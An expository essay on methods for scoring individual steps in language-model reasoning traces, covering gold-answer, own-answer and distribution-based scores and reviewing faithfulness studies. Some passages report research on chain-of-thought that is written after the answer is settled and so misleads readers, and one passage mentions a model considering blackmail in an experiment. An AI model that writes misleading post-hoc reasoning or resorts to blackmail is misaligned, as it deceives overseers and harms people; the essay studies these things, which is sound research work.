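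The tokens at the peaks were often words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". To test whether these words matter, Qian and colleagues set the probability of generating them to zero and measured accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell significantly, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. The decline was uneven, partly because the models generated substitutes, such as "But wait" for "Wait". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that such words are unnecessary for effective reasoning and that traces are often more efficient without them.

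Even if Qian and colleagues are right, their experiment concerns a type of word and average accuracy over a benchmark, so it cannot show which "Wait" in a given trace mattered, or whether it helped.

### Why a bound on average error cannot explain one trace

Qian and colleagues support the peaks with two theorems on the model's error rate. The upper bound is

error rate ≤ ½ [*H*(*Y*) − *I*],

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the correct answer across problems and *I* is the total information that the hidden states carry about it, both in bits. If the correct answers have an entropy of 5 bits and the hidden states carry 4.8 of them, the bound is 10%. The companion theorem gives a lower bound, which also falls as the information rises. More information thus permits a lower error rate over the whole set of problems, but neither bound identifies the problems that go wrong or the steps responsible.

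The formula fails for a single problem. There is only one correct answer, so its entropy is zero, the hidden states can carry no information about it, and the bound on the error rate is zero. Yet a model could get the problem wrong every time. This contradiction arises because the proof of the upper bound replaces the model's actual answer with the best possible guess from its hidden states. The bound therefore ignores the possibility that, on a wrong trace, the model had the information and failed to use it.

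The peaks also differ from the quantities in the theorems. *I* sums only what each hidden state adds to the earlier ones. Qian and colleagues measure each token's dependence on the gold answer separately, so a high peak could repeat information that earlier hidden states already contained.

### After the first error

On a wrong trace, a gold target can miss steps that the model's answer depends on, as in the example of Julie's book. Suppose every rollout after "12 × 2 = 46" keeps the 46 and reaches a wrong answer. The probability of 42 is then zero from that point on, so the addition, the subtraction and the halving all have a gold change of zero. But the answer of 31 depends on all three. Without the halving, for example, the model would have answered 62. An analyst who uses the gold target to find out why the model answered 31 learns only about the first line.

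Zero can be defended as the correct score for the later steps if the question is where the solution went wrong. Julie's solution went wrong at the multiplication, and the later steps were valid operations on a number that was already wrong. Blaming them would lead a developer to try to fix subtraction in a model that subtracts correctly, and a training reward that punished them would teach the model something false. This defence seems right to me for debugging and training, but it does not make the gold target an explanation of the wrong answer.

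The first fall in gold probability does not always mark where the reasoning failed, because the model may recover later. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a reward model on final outcomes alone, and its predicted probability that the text contains an error becomes high at the first wrong step. This works if every later step inherits the error. But reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, and for such traces the paper proposes removing retracted material and evaluating only the derivation still in use. Ton and colleagues expect gains to be zero or negative during a detour and positive again once the model returns to a productive path. On a trace with backtracking, an analyst should therefore look for the last fall from which the gold probability never recovered.

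Many wrong traces have no such clear fall. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) estimates the chance of a correct finish from successive points in traces by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-2.5-1.5B. On successful traces the chance typically rose toward 1 in several stages, while on failed traces it stayed low and fluctuated. Du and colleagues have a separate category, "never high", for traces on which this chance is never confidently above 50%.

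When the correct answer already has a low probability, even the most harmful step gets a gold score close to zero. If the probability is .04 before the step, the score cannot fall below −.04, even if the step reduces the probability to zero. A score that small may be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

### Problems the model never solves

If no rollout from any point reaches the correct answer, the gold change is zero at every step. This happened with Math-Shepherd on the wrong traces of the simulated model that failed at step 3.

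The same difficulty arises in training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem, so it gets no training signal when they all fail. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Learn*, removed such problems from the reinforcement learning stage for two small models. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 42.16% to 44.15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 39.21% to 41.65% for Llama3.2-1B.

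He and colleagues then made training data from the failures by giving a stronger model the question, the correct answer and one wrong attempt that had come fairly close. The stronger model identified the earliest error, explained it, and supplied the correct next step and a short solution. Training on this data raised the averages further, to 45.27% and 43.03%. The diagnosis still uses the correct answer, but it comes from another model's reading of the text. No one measured whether the supposed error changed the small model's chance of success, which was already zero.

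A supervisor like that of Ton and colleagues can also score steps on these problems, because it learns from the correct answers and does not need the original model to reach them. However, the supervisor must be trained, and its scores measure how much the text helps it predict the answer, which may differ from how much a step helps the model that wrote it.

### Scoring only correct traces

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by excluding traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) call a step important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. They delete steps, make the model answer immediately, and check whether at least four of five sampled answers are correct. The remaining steps must also form text the model would be reasonably likely to write, which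 rules out a "trace" that merely states the answer. They continue until they can delete no more steps.

They first cut off everything after the earliest point where the answer was secure. Their best method of choosing which of the remaining steps to delete left between 18% and 31% of them on average. They analysed only traces that ended correctly, on problems where the model failed at least 80% of the time without reasoning. The procedure deletes steps for as long as the trace still supports the correct answer, so it cannot start from a trace that supports a wrong one.

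Nikankin and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognize important steps from the model's internal activations. These classifiers were at least 80% accurate, while a strong language model that read the text was at most 60% accurate. All the labels came from correct traces, so it is unclear whether the classifiers would find the decisive steps in a wrong one. There, they might flag a step that would normally lead to a correct answer or one that the wrong answer depends on, and the training data contains no examples that distinguish the two.

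## Scoring steps toward the answer the model gave

An own-answer target can explain why the model answered 31 in the problem about Julie's book. It may give high scores to the addition, the subtraction and the halving, all of which score zero under a gold target.

Researchers use this target mainly to study faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. A model's answer could be fixed before the reasoning is written, so that the reasoning has no influence on it and misleads anyone who reads it as an explanation. This can happen whether the answer is right or wrong, so these studies can compare the model's answers with each other and don't need a gold answer.

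### The early-answering test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early test of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model. They sampled 100 traces, with a mean length of four sentences, for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer at each cut, and recorded how often that answer matched the one from the complete trace. If the answers match even when none of the reasoning is left, the reasoning did not change the answer. Reasoning that a model writes after settling on its conclusion is called post-hoc.

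The summary score is the area above a curve that plots the share of matching answers against how much of the trace remains. The score is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer, and it grows as the answer depends more on later sentences.

| Question set | Early-answering score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
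| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% on the last three sets. It made the model less accurate on HellaSwag, yet the score there is higher than on four sets where reasoning helped. LogiQA has the second-highest score although its accuracy barely moved, so the reasoning must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. A measure based on accuracy would have shown almost no effect there.

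In a second test, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, not the correct 7.2%. Because 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%. This test ranked the eight question sets in almost exactly the same order as early answering did.

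A measure based on the model's own answer can still depend heavily on whether that answer is correct. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied a simplified version of the test that measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Weak models often choose the same letter regardless of the question, which inflates this share, so they divided it by how often the model kept its letter when they shuffled the options. Across models and question sets, the corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction).

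Part of this connection is arithmetic. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions without reasoning and a share *b* with it, the two answers must agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. On ARC Easy both shares are 96%, so reasoning can have changed at most 8% of the answers. A low score there shows that the model did not need its reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would follow its reasoning on harder questions.

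### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, apply the same idea to single steps. Their reference answer is the one the model gives when forced to answer after its full trace, so this is an own-answer target. To score a step, they keep the trace up to and including that step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of the reference answer. They then alter the step by adding a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3 to the numbers in it, and measure the probability again. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it. They repeat both measurements after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, which they call the context.

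With *o* for the own answer, the four probabilities give two effects:

necessity = *P*(*o* | intact context, intact step) − *P*(*o* | intact context, altered step)

sufficiency = *P*(*o* | altered context, intact step) − *P*(*o* | altered context, altered step)

The True-Thinking Score is the average of their absolute values, ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

The second effect, sufficiency, is meant to detect steps that duplicate others. Suppose a trace calculates 24 and later checks the result. While the first calculation is intact, altering the check has little effect, so the check's necessity is low. If the earlier 24 is changed to 26, an intact check may still lead the model back to its original answer, in which case the check's sufficiency is high. Because altering a number also puts a false statement into the trace, the score can credit a step that the model would always write correctly,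 like the one that scored zero in Du and colleagues' Boolean example.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal causal effect, which they take to be a score of at most 0.005, or an average effect of half a percentage point. In the 2026 revision of the paper, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH, a set of competition problems, counted as decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations. The steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote on problems from AIME, a harder competition, averaged around 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

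These shares probably overstate how much of the reasoning is useless, because forced answers undervalue preparatory steps. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, a pattern that forced answers would produce even if the early steps were essential.

The alterations are also text that the model would not have written. In one example, the model had already simplified an expression to cot *x* and was checking the result. Altering the check to include a false trigonometric identity changed the probability of cot *x* by less than one part in a hundred billion. The check may not have influenced the answer, or the model may have ignored an obvious error. Macar and colleagues found that such edits can understate influence. They inserted sentences that discouraged blackmail into traces where a model was considering it. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces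 mostly had effects near zero, while sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects. That evidence concerns decisions, and altered numbers in mathematics may behave differently.

Pruning provides some independent support for the scores. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy on MATH when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces and prompted it again, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average reasoning length fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper reports the reduction as 66%, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and the average length fell from 349 to 279 tokens.

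### Equal credit for opposite effects

The absolute values matter most on wrong traces. In the earlier question about the binary digits of 66666, a trace that ends in the wrong answer, 20, might contain two steps. In one, the model multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20. In the other, it notes that the leading 6 needs only 3 binary digits, which points to the correct answer, 19.

| Invented probability of 20 | Multiplication | Remark on the leading 6 |
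|---|---|---|
| Intact context, intact step | .70 | .50 |
| Intact context, altered step | .45 | .75 |
| Altered context, intact step | .40 | .05 |
| Altered context, altered step | .05 | .40 |

The multiplication has a necessity of +.25 and a sufficiency of +.35. The remark has a necessity of −.25 and a sufficiency of −.35. Both get a True-Thinking Score of .30, although the multiplication produced the error and the remark nearly prevented it.

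Zhao and colleagues chose this deliberately. They note that the sign reflects whether a step is helpful or harmful, and they want to measure how much the model uses the step in either case. Equal scores are reasonable for that purpose, since the model used both steps. Signed effects could also cancel when averaged if a step pushed toward the answer in one context and away from it in the other.

However, the score doesn't fully explain a wrong answer. A developer who inspected the highest-scoring steps would find the multiplication and the remark side by side, with nothing to show which one to correct. Zhao and colleagues also suggest exploring the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, but on this trace that would reward the mistake as much as the attempt to fix it. Reporting the two signed effects next to the score would avoid the problem without extra computation, since the method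 already calculates them.

### Own-answer scores tested by accuracy

The pruning experiments introduce a second mismatch, because the score measures influence on the model's own answer while Zhao and colleagues judge pruning by accuracy. The two tests agree when the model's answer is correct, but a pruned trace that still leads to the same wrong answer counts as a failure even though it preserves what the score measures. If pruning corrects the answer, accuracy improves even though the deleted steps clearly influenced the original answer.

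Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the answers stayed the same. If a model solves 88% of problems both before and after pruning, its answers could match on as few as 76% of all problems, by the same arithmetic as for ARC Easy. The real agreement is probably much higher, and counting matches with the original answers would measure it directly.

The paper also switches between the model's answer and the correct one. It defines the reference as the answer from the full trace, but then describes a step with high sufficiency as able to elicit "the correct answer". Later, Zhao and colleagues measure how much dropping a step lowers the probability of the gold answer and call this equivalent to their necessity effect. The two can be equivalent only when the trace ends in the correct answer.

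Their steering tests also depend on the gold answer. These tests add a vector to the model's internal state to make it use or ignore an altered step. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC competition problems, the vector made the model abandon a correct answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector. This is good evidence that the scores correspond to something inside the model. But every case started from a correct answer, so the tests do not show whether the vector works the same way on problems the model gets wrong.

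Confusing the model's answer with the gold answer has a limited effect on MATH, because changing to a gold target would not change the scores on correct traces. If 12% of all steps belong to wrong traces, the share of low-scoring steps can change by at most 12 percentage points, so Qwen3.6-35B's share would still be close to half or higher. The effect can be much larger on harder problems. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, measured 90.8% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a 500-problem version of MATH but only 51.5% on AIME 2024. Zhao and colleagues scored the same model on AIME problems from 2020 to 2024. If its accuracy there was similar, calling the reference answer correct would be wrong for about half of the traces.

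### Interventional step credit uses a third answer

Li and colleagues propose a score that changes the model rather than the text. They object to changing the text because a model can repair altered text as it continues, and the steps left after a deletion may still carry the deleted information. For example, if "12 × 2 = 24" is deleted but "12 + 24 = 36" remains, the trace still contains the 24. This objection also applies to pruning tests.

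Their method trains a copy of the model to make one step less likely, a procedure known as unlearning. A second term in the training keeps the copy close to the original on other traces. The idea is that a model may already have prepared its next step internally before writing it, so unlearning the step should weaken that preparation. *h* is the question together with the reasoning before the step. The original model answers directly from *h*, which gives an answer *a*, and the score is

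credit = |ln *P*(*a* | *h*, original model) − ln *P*(*a* | *h*, altered model)|,

with each logarithm averaged over the tokens of the answer. Both models see only the text before the step.

The answer *a* is therefore an interim answer, the one the model would give just before the step, rather than the gold answer or the model's own final answer. It can change from step to step. The method adapts *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), which also unlearns single steps but measures the effect on the model's initial prediction, without any reasoning in the prompt.

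In the invented trace from the digits problem, the most probable answer is 19 at the start, with probability .50, and 20 after step 1. If the model's direct answers follow these probabilities, the credit of step 1 measures a change in confidence in 19, while the credits of steps 2, 3 and 4 measure changes in confidence in 20. Ranking the four steps would therefore mix effects on the correct answer with effects on the wrong one, and taking absolute values would again hide whether each step raised or lowered confidence. The mixing stops once the model settles on its final answer, because the interim answer is then the same as the model's own answer, but the model may already have made its decisive mistake by then.

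A correct trace can have the same problem if the model's early guesses are wrong. Li and colleagues fixed the answer at each step to isolate the effect of the unlearning, which is sensible for that purpose. Fixing the answer also lets preparatory steps get credit before they bring the model closer to the gold answer.

All the direct evidence for the method comes from correct traces. Li and colleagues calculated credits for 1,000 correct traces per model and tested pruning on 50 correct traces. Deleting the lowest-scoring steps preserved accuracy better than two competing methods. They then trained a small classifier to predict which steps have high credit and used it in reinforcement learning. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 62% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, while its average accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. The training used step credit only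 for correct attempts and treated every step of a wrong attempt alike. In a smaller comparison, training with labels from unlearning produced shorter responses than training with labels from altered text, at similar accuracy.

The method could be adapted to wrong traces without much extra work. Most of the compute goes into training a separate altered model for every step. Once that model is trained, calculating its probability for the gold answer and the original model's own answer, as well as the interim answer, takes little more compute.

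### When the own answer was unusual

Because models sample their answers, an analyst may happen to study a trace whose answer the model gives on only 5% of its attempts. Own-answer scores will then describe how this unusual run reached its answer, but not what the model normally does with the question.

Answers that start with a low probability also tend to produce larger scores. If the model is certain of its answer by the end of the trace, the changes in that answer's probability sum to .95 if it began at 5%, but only .10 if it began at 90%. A wrong trace can therefore contain more high-scoring steps than a correct one simply because its answer was less likely at the start. In Du and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the probability of the eventual wrong answer was confidently above 50% throughout the trace in only 1–3% of wrong responses without thinking mode and 12.4% with it.

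Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, show that the answer at the end of a trace can differ from the one its earlier parts usually lead to. They generated one trace per problem, cut it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and let the model complete the solution from each cut. In one case the trace ended in the wrong answer, 50, but the most frequent answer among the completions was the correct one, 96. Using the most frequent answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and up to 10 on AIME 2025. Each exam has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. Answers also varied more between cuts when the original trace was wrong.

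One model's score fell by 6.66 points, which requires at least two cases in which the last answer was right and the most frequent one wrong, although Hammoud and colleagues say they saw none. Even so, the example of 50 and 96 shows the difficulty for attribution. Hammoud and colleagues generated the original traces by always taking the most probable next token rather than sampling at random, and this can still lead to an answer that most other continuations would not reach.

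Scoring steps toward the model's answer, 50, would probably identify a late step where this trace went wrong. That helps someone investigating this response, for instance because it caused harm, but a developer who wants to improve the model could waste time on a mistake that rarely recurs. Before scoring any steps, the developer could sample 50 responses to the question to see how often the model gives that answer, then choose a trace that ends in the most common wrong answer.

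Averaging over many traces is another option. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims about a model. In one experiment, they generated 500 traces per prompt, grouped similar sentences, and averaged each group's effect on the probability of a "yes". This worked because "yes" meant the same thing in every trace. The model's answers to an open question differ between traces, so an average needs one fixed answer as its target.

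### Reasoning written to fit a wrong answer

A trace may look like an argument for its wrong answer without being enough to produce that answer. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* while building a collection of simulated student errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a school mathematics problem and a wrong answer, and asked for reasoning that a seventh-grade student might use to get there. They then hid the final answer and had another model continue from the reasoning. This resembles early answering with only the last line removed, except that the reasoning was written to fit an answer chosen beforehand.

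The second model reached the intended wrong answer from 42.9% of the generated traces (11,397 of 26,584). That total includes implausible traces, but a language model acting as judge gave 67.3% of all the traces the highest score for realism. Even if every successful trace was among these, more than a third of the most realistic traces failed to lead the second model to the intended answer.

In one problem, a woman buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The generated reasoning, a failed attempt at realism, correctly finds that the package held 10 spoons, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the required answer of 4. An own-answer score would probably give that subtraction nearly all the credit, since everything before it supports 10.

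The result also depends on the model that continues the reasoning. Ikram and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to carry student errors forward. On a separate set of student solutions, it reached the student's wrong answer 70.2% of the time, so it may have caused some of the failures on the generated traces. However, its training included the same problems as the generated traces, which should have made the wrong answers easier to recover.

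More capable models were often worse at following the errors. When instructed to preserve every mistake, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's answer from only 21.6% of the separate solutions and the correct answer from 70.4%. An analyst explaining why a model gave a wrong answer should therefore calculate own-answer scores with that same model, because a stronger one may correct the error whose influence the scores are meant to measure.

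## Scoring steps by the shift in the whole answer distribution

A gold or own-answer target requires the analyst to choose one answer. A distribution target compares all the answers at once, so it can score a step even when nobody knows the correct answer, or when the trace ended in an answer the model rarely gives. However, the score doesn't show which answer became more likely. Bogdan and colleagues' use of KL divergence as a distribution target shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of the approach.

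### Comparing rollouts with and without a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues ran their main experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They gave it 1,000 problems from MATH ten times each and chose ten difficult ones that it solved in 25–75% of its attempts. For each problem they generated one correct and one wrong trace, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. They ignored the rest of a trace once more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

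A sentence's *resampling importance* is the KL divergence between two answer distributions. One comes from 100 rollouts that start just before the sentence, so the model writes a replacement for it, and the other comes from 100 rollouts that start just after it. The rollouts from after one sentence also serve as the rollouts from before the next, but a trace of average length could still need about 14,000 rollouts.

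Often the replacement only repeats the original sentence in other words, and the comparison then shows little about what the sentence contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore define a second score, *counterfactual importance*, which uses only replacements with a different meaning:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence).

A small embedding model turns the original sentence and its replacement into vectors. The replacement counts as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is below 0.8. This threshold was chosen because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements pass the filter.

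The filter can change a score a lot. Let *s* be the share of replacements that it discards as similar, and suppose that these lead to the same answers as the original sentence. Then, for every answer *a*,

*q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*) = (1 − *s*) × [*q*(*a*) − *d*(*a*)],

where *p* and *q* are again the probabilities before and after the step, and *d*(*a*) is the probability of the answer after a different sentence. If 90% of the replacements are paraphrases, a difference of .50 between the original sentence and a truly different one appears as a change of only .05 without the filter. KL shrinks by at least the same factor, and by roughly its square when the changes are small. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered score may overestimate sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar words. Under this assumption, however, the unfiltered score can only come out lower than the filtered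 one, apart from sampling noise.

### Plans and doubts score higher than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function. Calculations and algebra made up 32.7% of the sentences, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14.0%.

When KL was first measured between forced answers, with 100 at each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. With rollouts and the filter, plans and expressions of uncertainty had larger effects than calculations and recalled facts. These results are compatible because forced answers undervalue preparatory steps, such as deciding to convert a number to decimal. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

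The filter may partly explain the low scores for calculations. On a wrong trace, the most informative replacement for a faulty calculation is the same calculation with the right number. But a sentence that counts 48 of something has almost the same wording as one that counts 49, so the embedding model may rate them as similar. The filter would then discard the comparison that shows the effect of the mistake. Bogdan and colleagues did find that a smaller share of replacements counted as different for calculations than for plans or expressions of uncertainty. The results from the Llama model do not show whether the filter lowers the scores, because they come from the same method.

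Attention patterns inside the model provide some weak support. Certain attention heads, the components that control which earlier text the model draws on, concentrated on a few sentences in each trace. These sentences were often plans and expressions of uncertainty, but also self-checks, which had fairly low counterfactual importance. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only .22.

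The averages by sentence type combine correct and wrong traces, so they don't show whether plans matter as much when the model ends up wrong.

### What an accuracy curve adds

Bogdan and colleagues introduce counterfactual importance to measure how strongly a sentence causes the answer to be incorrect. KL divergence cannot measure this because it is positive whether the answers move toward or away from the correct one. Their graphs of individual traces plot accuracy instead, which they consider more intuitive. In a summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they call a sentence important if it changes average accuracy.

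A follow-up post, *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, describes the score as a KL divergence between accuracies. That version only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so step 3 of the invented trace would score zero. Two studies of "counterfactual importance" may therefore be measuring different quantities. The post also uses only 12 rollouts, which it splits into similar and different replacements.

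The real trace about the binary digits of 66666 shows why accuracy is worth plotting. The model calculates 5 × 4 = 20 in sentence 8 and repeats that result in sentence 11. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count, and sentence 13 proposes calculating the decimal value of the number first. Bogdan and colleagues found that accuracy among the rollouts declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

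Forced answers missed this turning point, where their accuracy was 0. The model first reached the decimal value, 419,430, in sentence 32 and the correct answer, 19, in sentence 41. It then spent about thirty more sentences on why 5 × 4 still gave 20, and the rollouts did not all end in 19 until after that.

Bogdan and colleagues also list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In the two that led to the correct answer, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and converting it step by step. In one of the three that led to a wrong answer, the model began by writing the first digit as 0110, with its leading zero.

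KL would have picked out sentence 13 without showing that it helped. Suppose that a sentence raises the probability of 19 from .30 to .80 and lowers that of 20 from .70 to .20. Its KL is .58 nats, and a sentence that does the reverse has a KL of .53. An accuracy curve rises in the first case and falls in the second.

When a trace ends in a wrong answer, an accuracy curve tracks only the gold answer. The same rollouts can also provide a curve for the answer the model gave.

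Bogdan and colleagues use a signed score to measure how one sentence affects a later one. They take the probability that the later sentence, or a close match, appears when the model keeps the earlier sentence, and subtract the probability that it appears when the model writes something different instead.

One example from Bogdan and colleagues is a trace that reaches a wrong answer. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers from 1 to 488, and the correct answer is 90. The model counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and got 89. The sentence that stated this result made several later checks more likely, one of them by .28. But the quoted checks concern the hundreds and tens places, where the model's count of fours was already right. These scores help explain why the model spent so much text on checking. They have a direction because the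 analyst chose a later sentence as the target, just as a gold or own-answer score depends on choosing an answer.

### Objections to KL and the best reply

Du and colleagues prefer advantages to KL because KL has no direction and shifts in probability among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They also object that filtering for different replacements leaves too few when the next step is nearly certain. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

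A shortage of replacements also makes KL too high on average. Two samples from the same distribution rarely contain each answer equally often, and KL cannot be negative, so chance differences never cancel out. If *k* answers are possible and the two samples contain *n* and *m* rollouts, a sentence with no effect at all gets an average score of roughly

(*k* − 1)/2 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

With five possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, the bias is .04 nats. With only eight different replacements on one side, it is about .27, which is higher than the KL of three of the four steps in the invented trace. The formula is only approximate for such small samples, but the bias is real. The difference between two estimated probabilities has no such bias, because it is as likely to be too high as too low. An analyst can measure the bias by calculating KL between two sets of rollouts from the same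 point, where the true KL is zero.

This bias probably doesn't explain why plans and expressions of uncertainty scored highest. They had more usable replacements than calculations did, so their scores should be less inflated.

The best reply to the other objections is that KL doesn't require an analyst to know in advance which answers matter. An answer that looks irrelevant may show how the model interpreted the question. Suppose that early in the digits problem, the model gives 19 and 20 with probability .40 each. In the other 20% of cases, it misreads the question and answers 6, the number of decimal digits in 419,430. The model then writes a sentence saying that the question is about binary digits, and the probabilities of 19 and 20 rise to .50 each.

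If the trace ends in 20, the gold and own-answer scores of this sentence are both +.10, and the log-ratio between the two answers does not change. None of these numbers shows that the sentence ruled out a misreading. KL responds to the disappearance of 6, and it would also respond if a sentence introduced a new misreading. On a wrong trace, KL is therefore useful for finding the points where an alternative answer appeared or disappeared. Because KL does not show which answers gained or lost probability, the analyst can list them at those points.

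I find this a convincing argument for using KL to search a trace, but not for using KL alone to explain an error. KL also doesn't address the noise.

### Answers that disappear and answers that mean the same

In the misreading example, KL is infinite because the formula contains ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)], and the answer 6 has probability .20 before the sentence and zero after it. Real rollouts can easily give an infinite score too, because a rare answer may turn up once in 100 attempts and not in the next 100. Reversing the order of the distributions gives .22 nats here, but the reversed score is infinite whenever a new answer appears.

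The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small number to the count of every answer before calculating the probabilities. The size of that number can change which sentence ranks first. The table compares the sentence that rules out the misreading with the earlier example, which raises the probability of 19 from .30 to .80. It assumes 100 rollouts on each side and three possible answers.

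| Added to each count | KL when 6 disappears (nats) | KL when 19 rises from .30 to .80 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| 0.000001 | 3.18 | 0.58 |

With very light smoothing, the first score mostly reflects the number the analyst added. Published KL scores are therefore hard to compare unless researchers report how they smoothed the counts. Total variation distance needs no smoothing and gives .20 for the first sentence and .50 for the second.

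Analysts also have to merge equivalent answers before they calculate KL. Suppose that before a sentence, half of the rollouts end in "19" and half in "19 bits", and that after it the shares are 90% and 10%. If these count as two answers, the KL is .51 nats and entropy falls, even though every rollout gave the same answer.

This step is harder for a distribution target than for a gold or own-answer score, which only requires checking whether each rollout matches one reference answer. KL requires sorting all the answers into groups. Software can usually test whether two numbers or formulas are equal, but grouping free text takes judgement. Macar and colleagues, for example, had a language model sort responses to a blackmail scenario into six categories.

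Merging too many answers is also a mistake. If an analyst groups all the wrong answers together, 20 and 6 count as the same answer, and KL can't detect a change from one to the other.

### Entropy gain and targeted gain

*Think or Not?* measures entropy instead of KL, and it forces the model to answer instead of using rollouts. For multiple-choice questions, it uses the model's probabilities for the options. For numerical answers, it searches through continuations one token at a time, multiplies the token probabilities along each path, and keeps the five most probable answers. The search avoids sampling noise, but it can still list "0.5" and "1/2" as separate answers. The correct answer can also drop out of the top five, which is most likely on a wrong trace.

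The first of its two scores is the drop in entropy over these answers. The second, targeted information gain, is the log version of the gold target with the sign reversed, so the printed formula gives a lower score when the model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

The graphs in *Think or Not?* avoid this problem because they plot entropy and the probability of the correct answer directly, with separate curves for traces that ended in correct and wrong answers. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered correctly, entropy fell over the trace and the probability of the correct answer rose. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and MuSR, a set of questions about long stories, the entropy curves for correct and wrong traces separated smoothly.

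Low entropy is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct. However, the correct traces had lower entropy even before the model wrote any reasoning, especially on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, so part of the gap reflects how easy the questions were for the model rather than the quality of individual steps.

On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers, entropy first rose and then fell. *Think or Not?* suggests that the early steps may reduce overconfidence. A successful correction would also produce this pattern. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from .10 to .50 in one step and from .50 to .90 in the next. Both steps raise it by .40, but the first has an entropy gain of −.37 nats, because it makes the model less certain of a wrong answer, and the second has a gain of +.37 nats.

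### Confident errors

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer holds the probability, so it also falls when a model becomes sure of a wrong answer. In the invented trace that ends in 20, every step has a positive entropy gain, although the probability of the correct answer falls from .50 to .02.

*Think or Not?* includes a murder mystery from MuSR in which Charlotte was killed with a stun gun and the suspects are Letti and Deborah. The model's reasoning lists that Letti bought a stun gun, took classes in using one, and had dinner alone with Charlotte. It answers Letti, but the correct answer is Deborah. With its normal reasoning, the model got this question wrong in all five attempts. If its confidence in Letti grew with each of these observations, each would have a positive entropy gain and a positive own-answer score, but a negative gold score.

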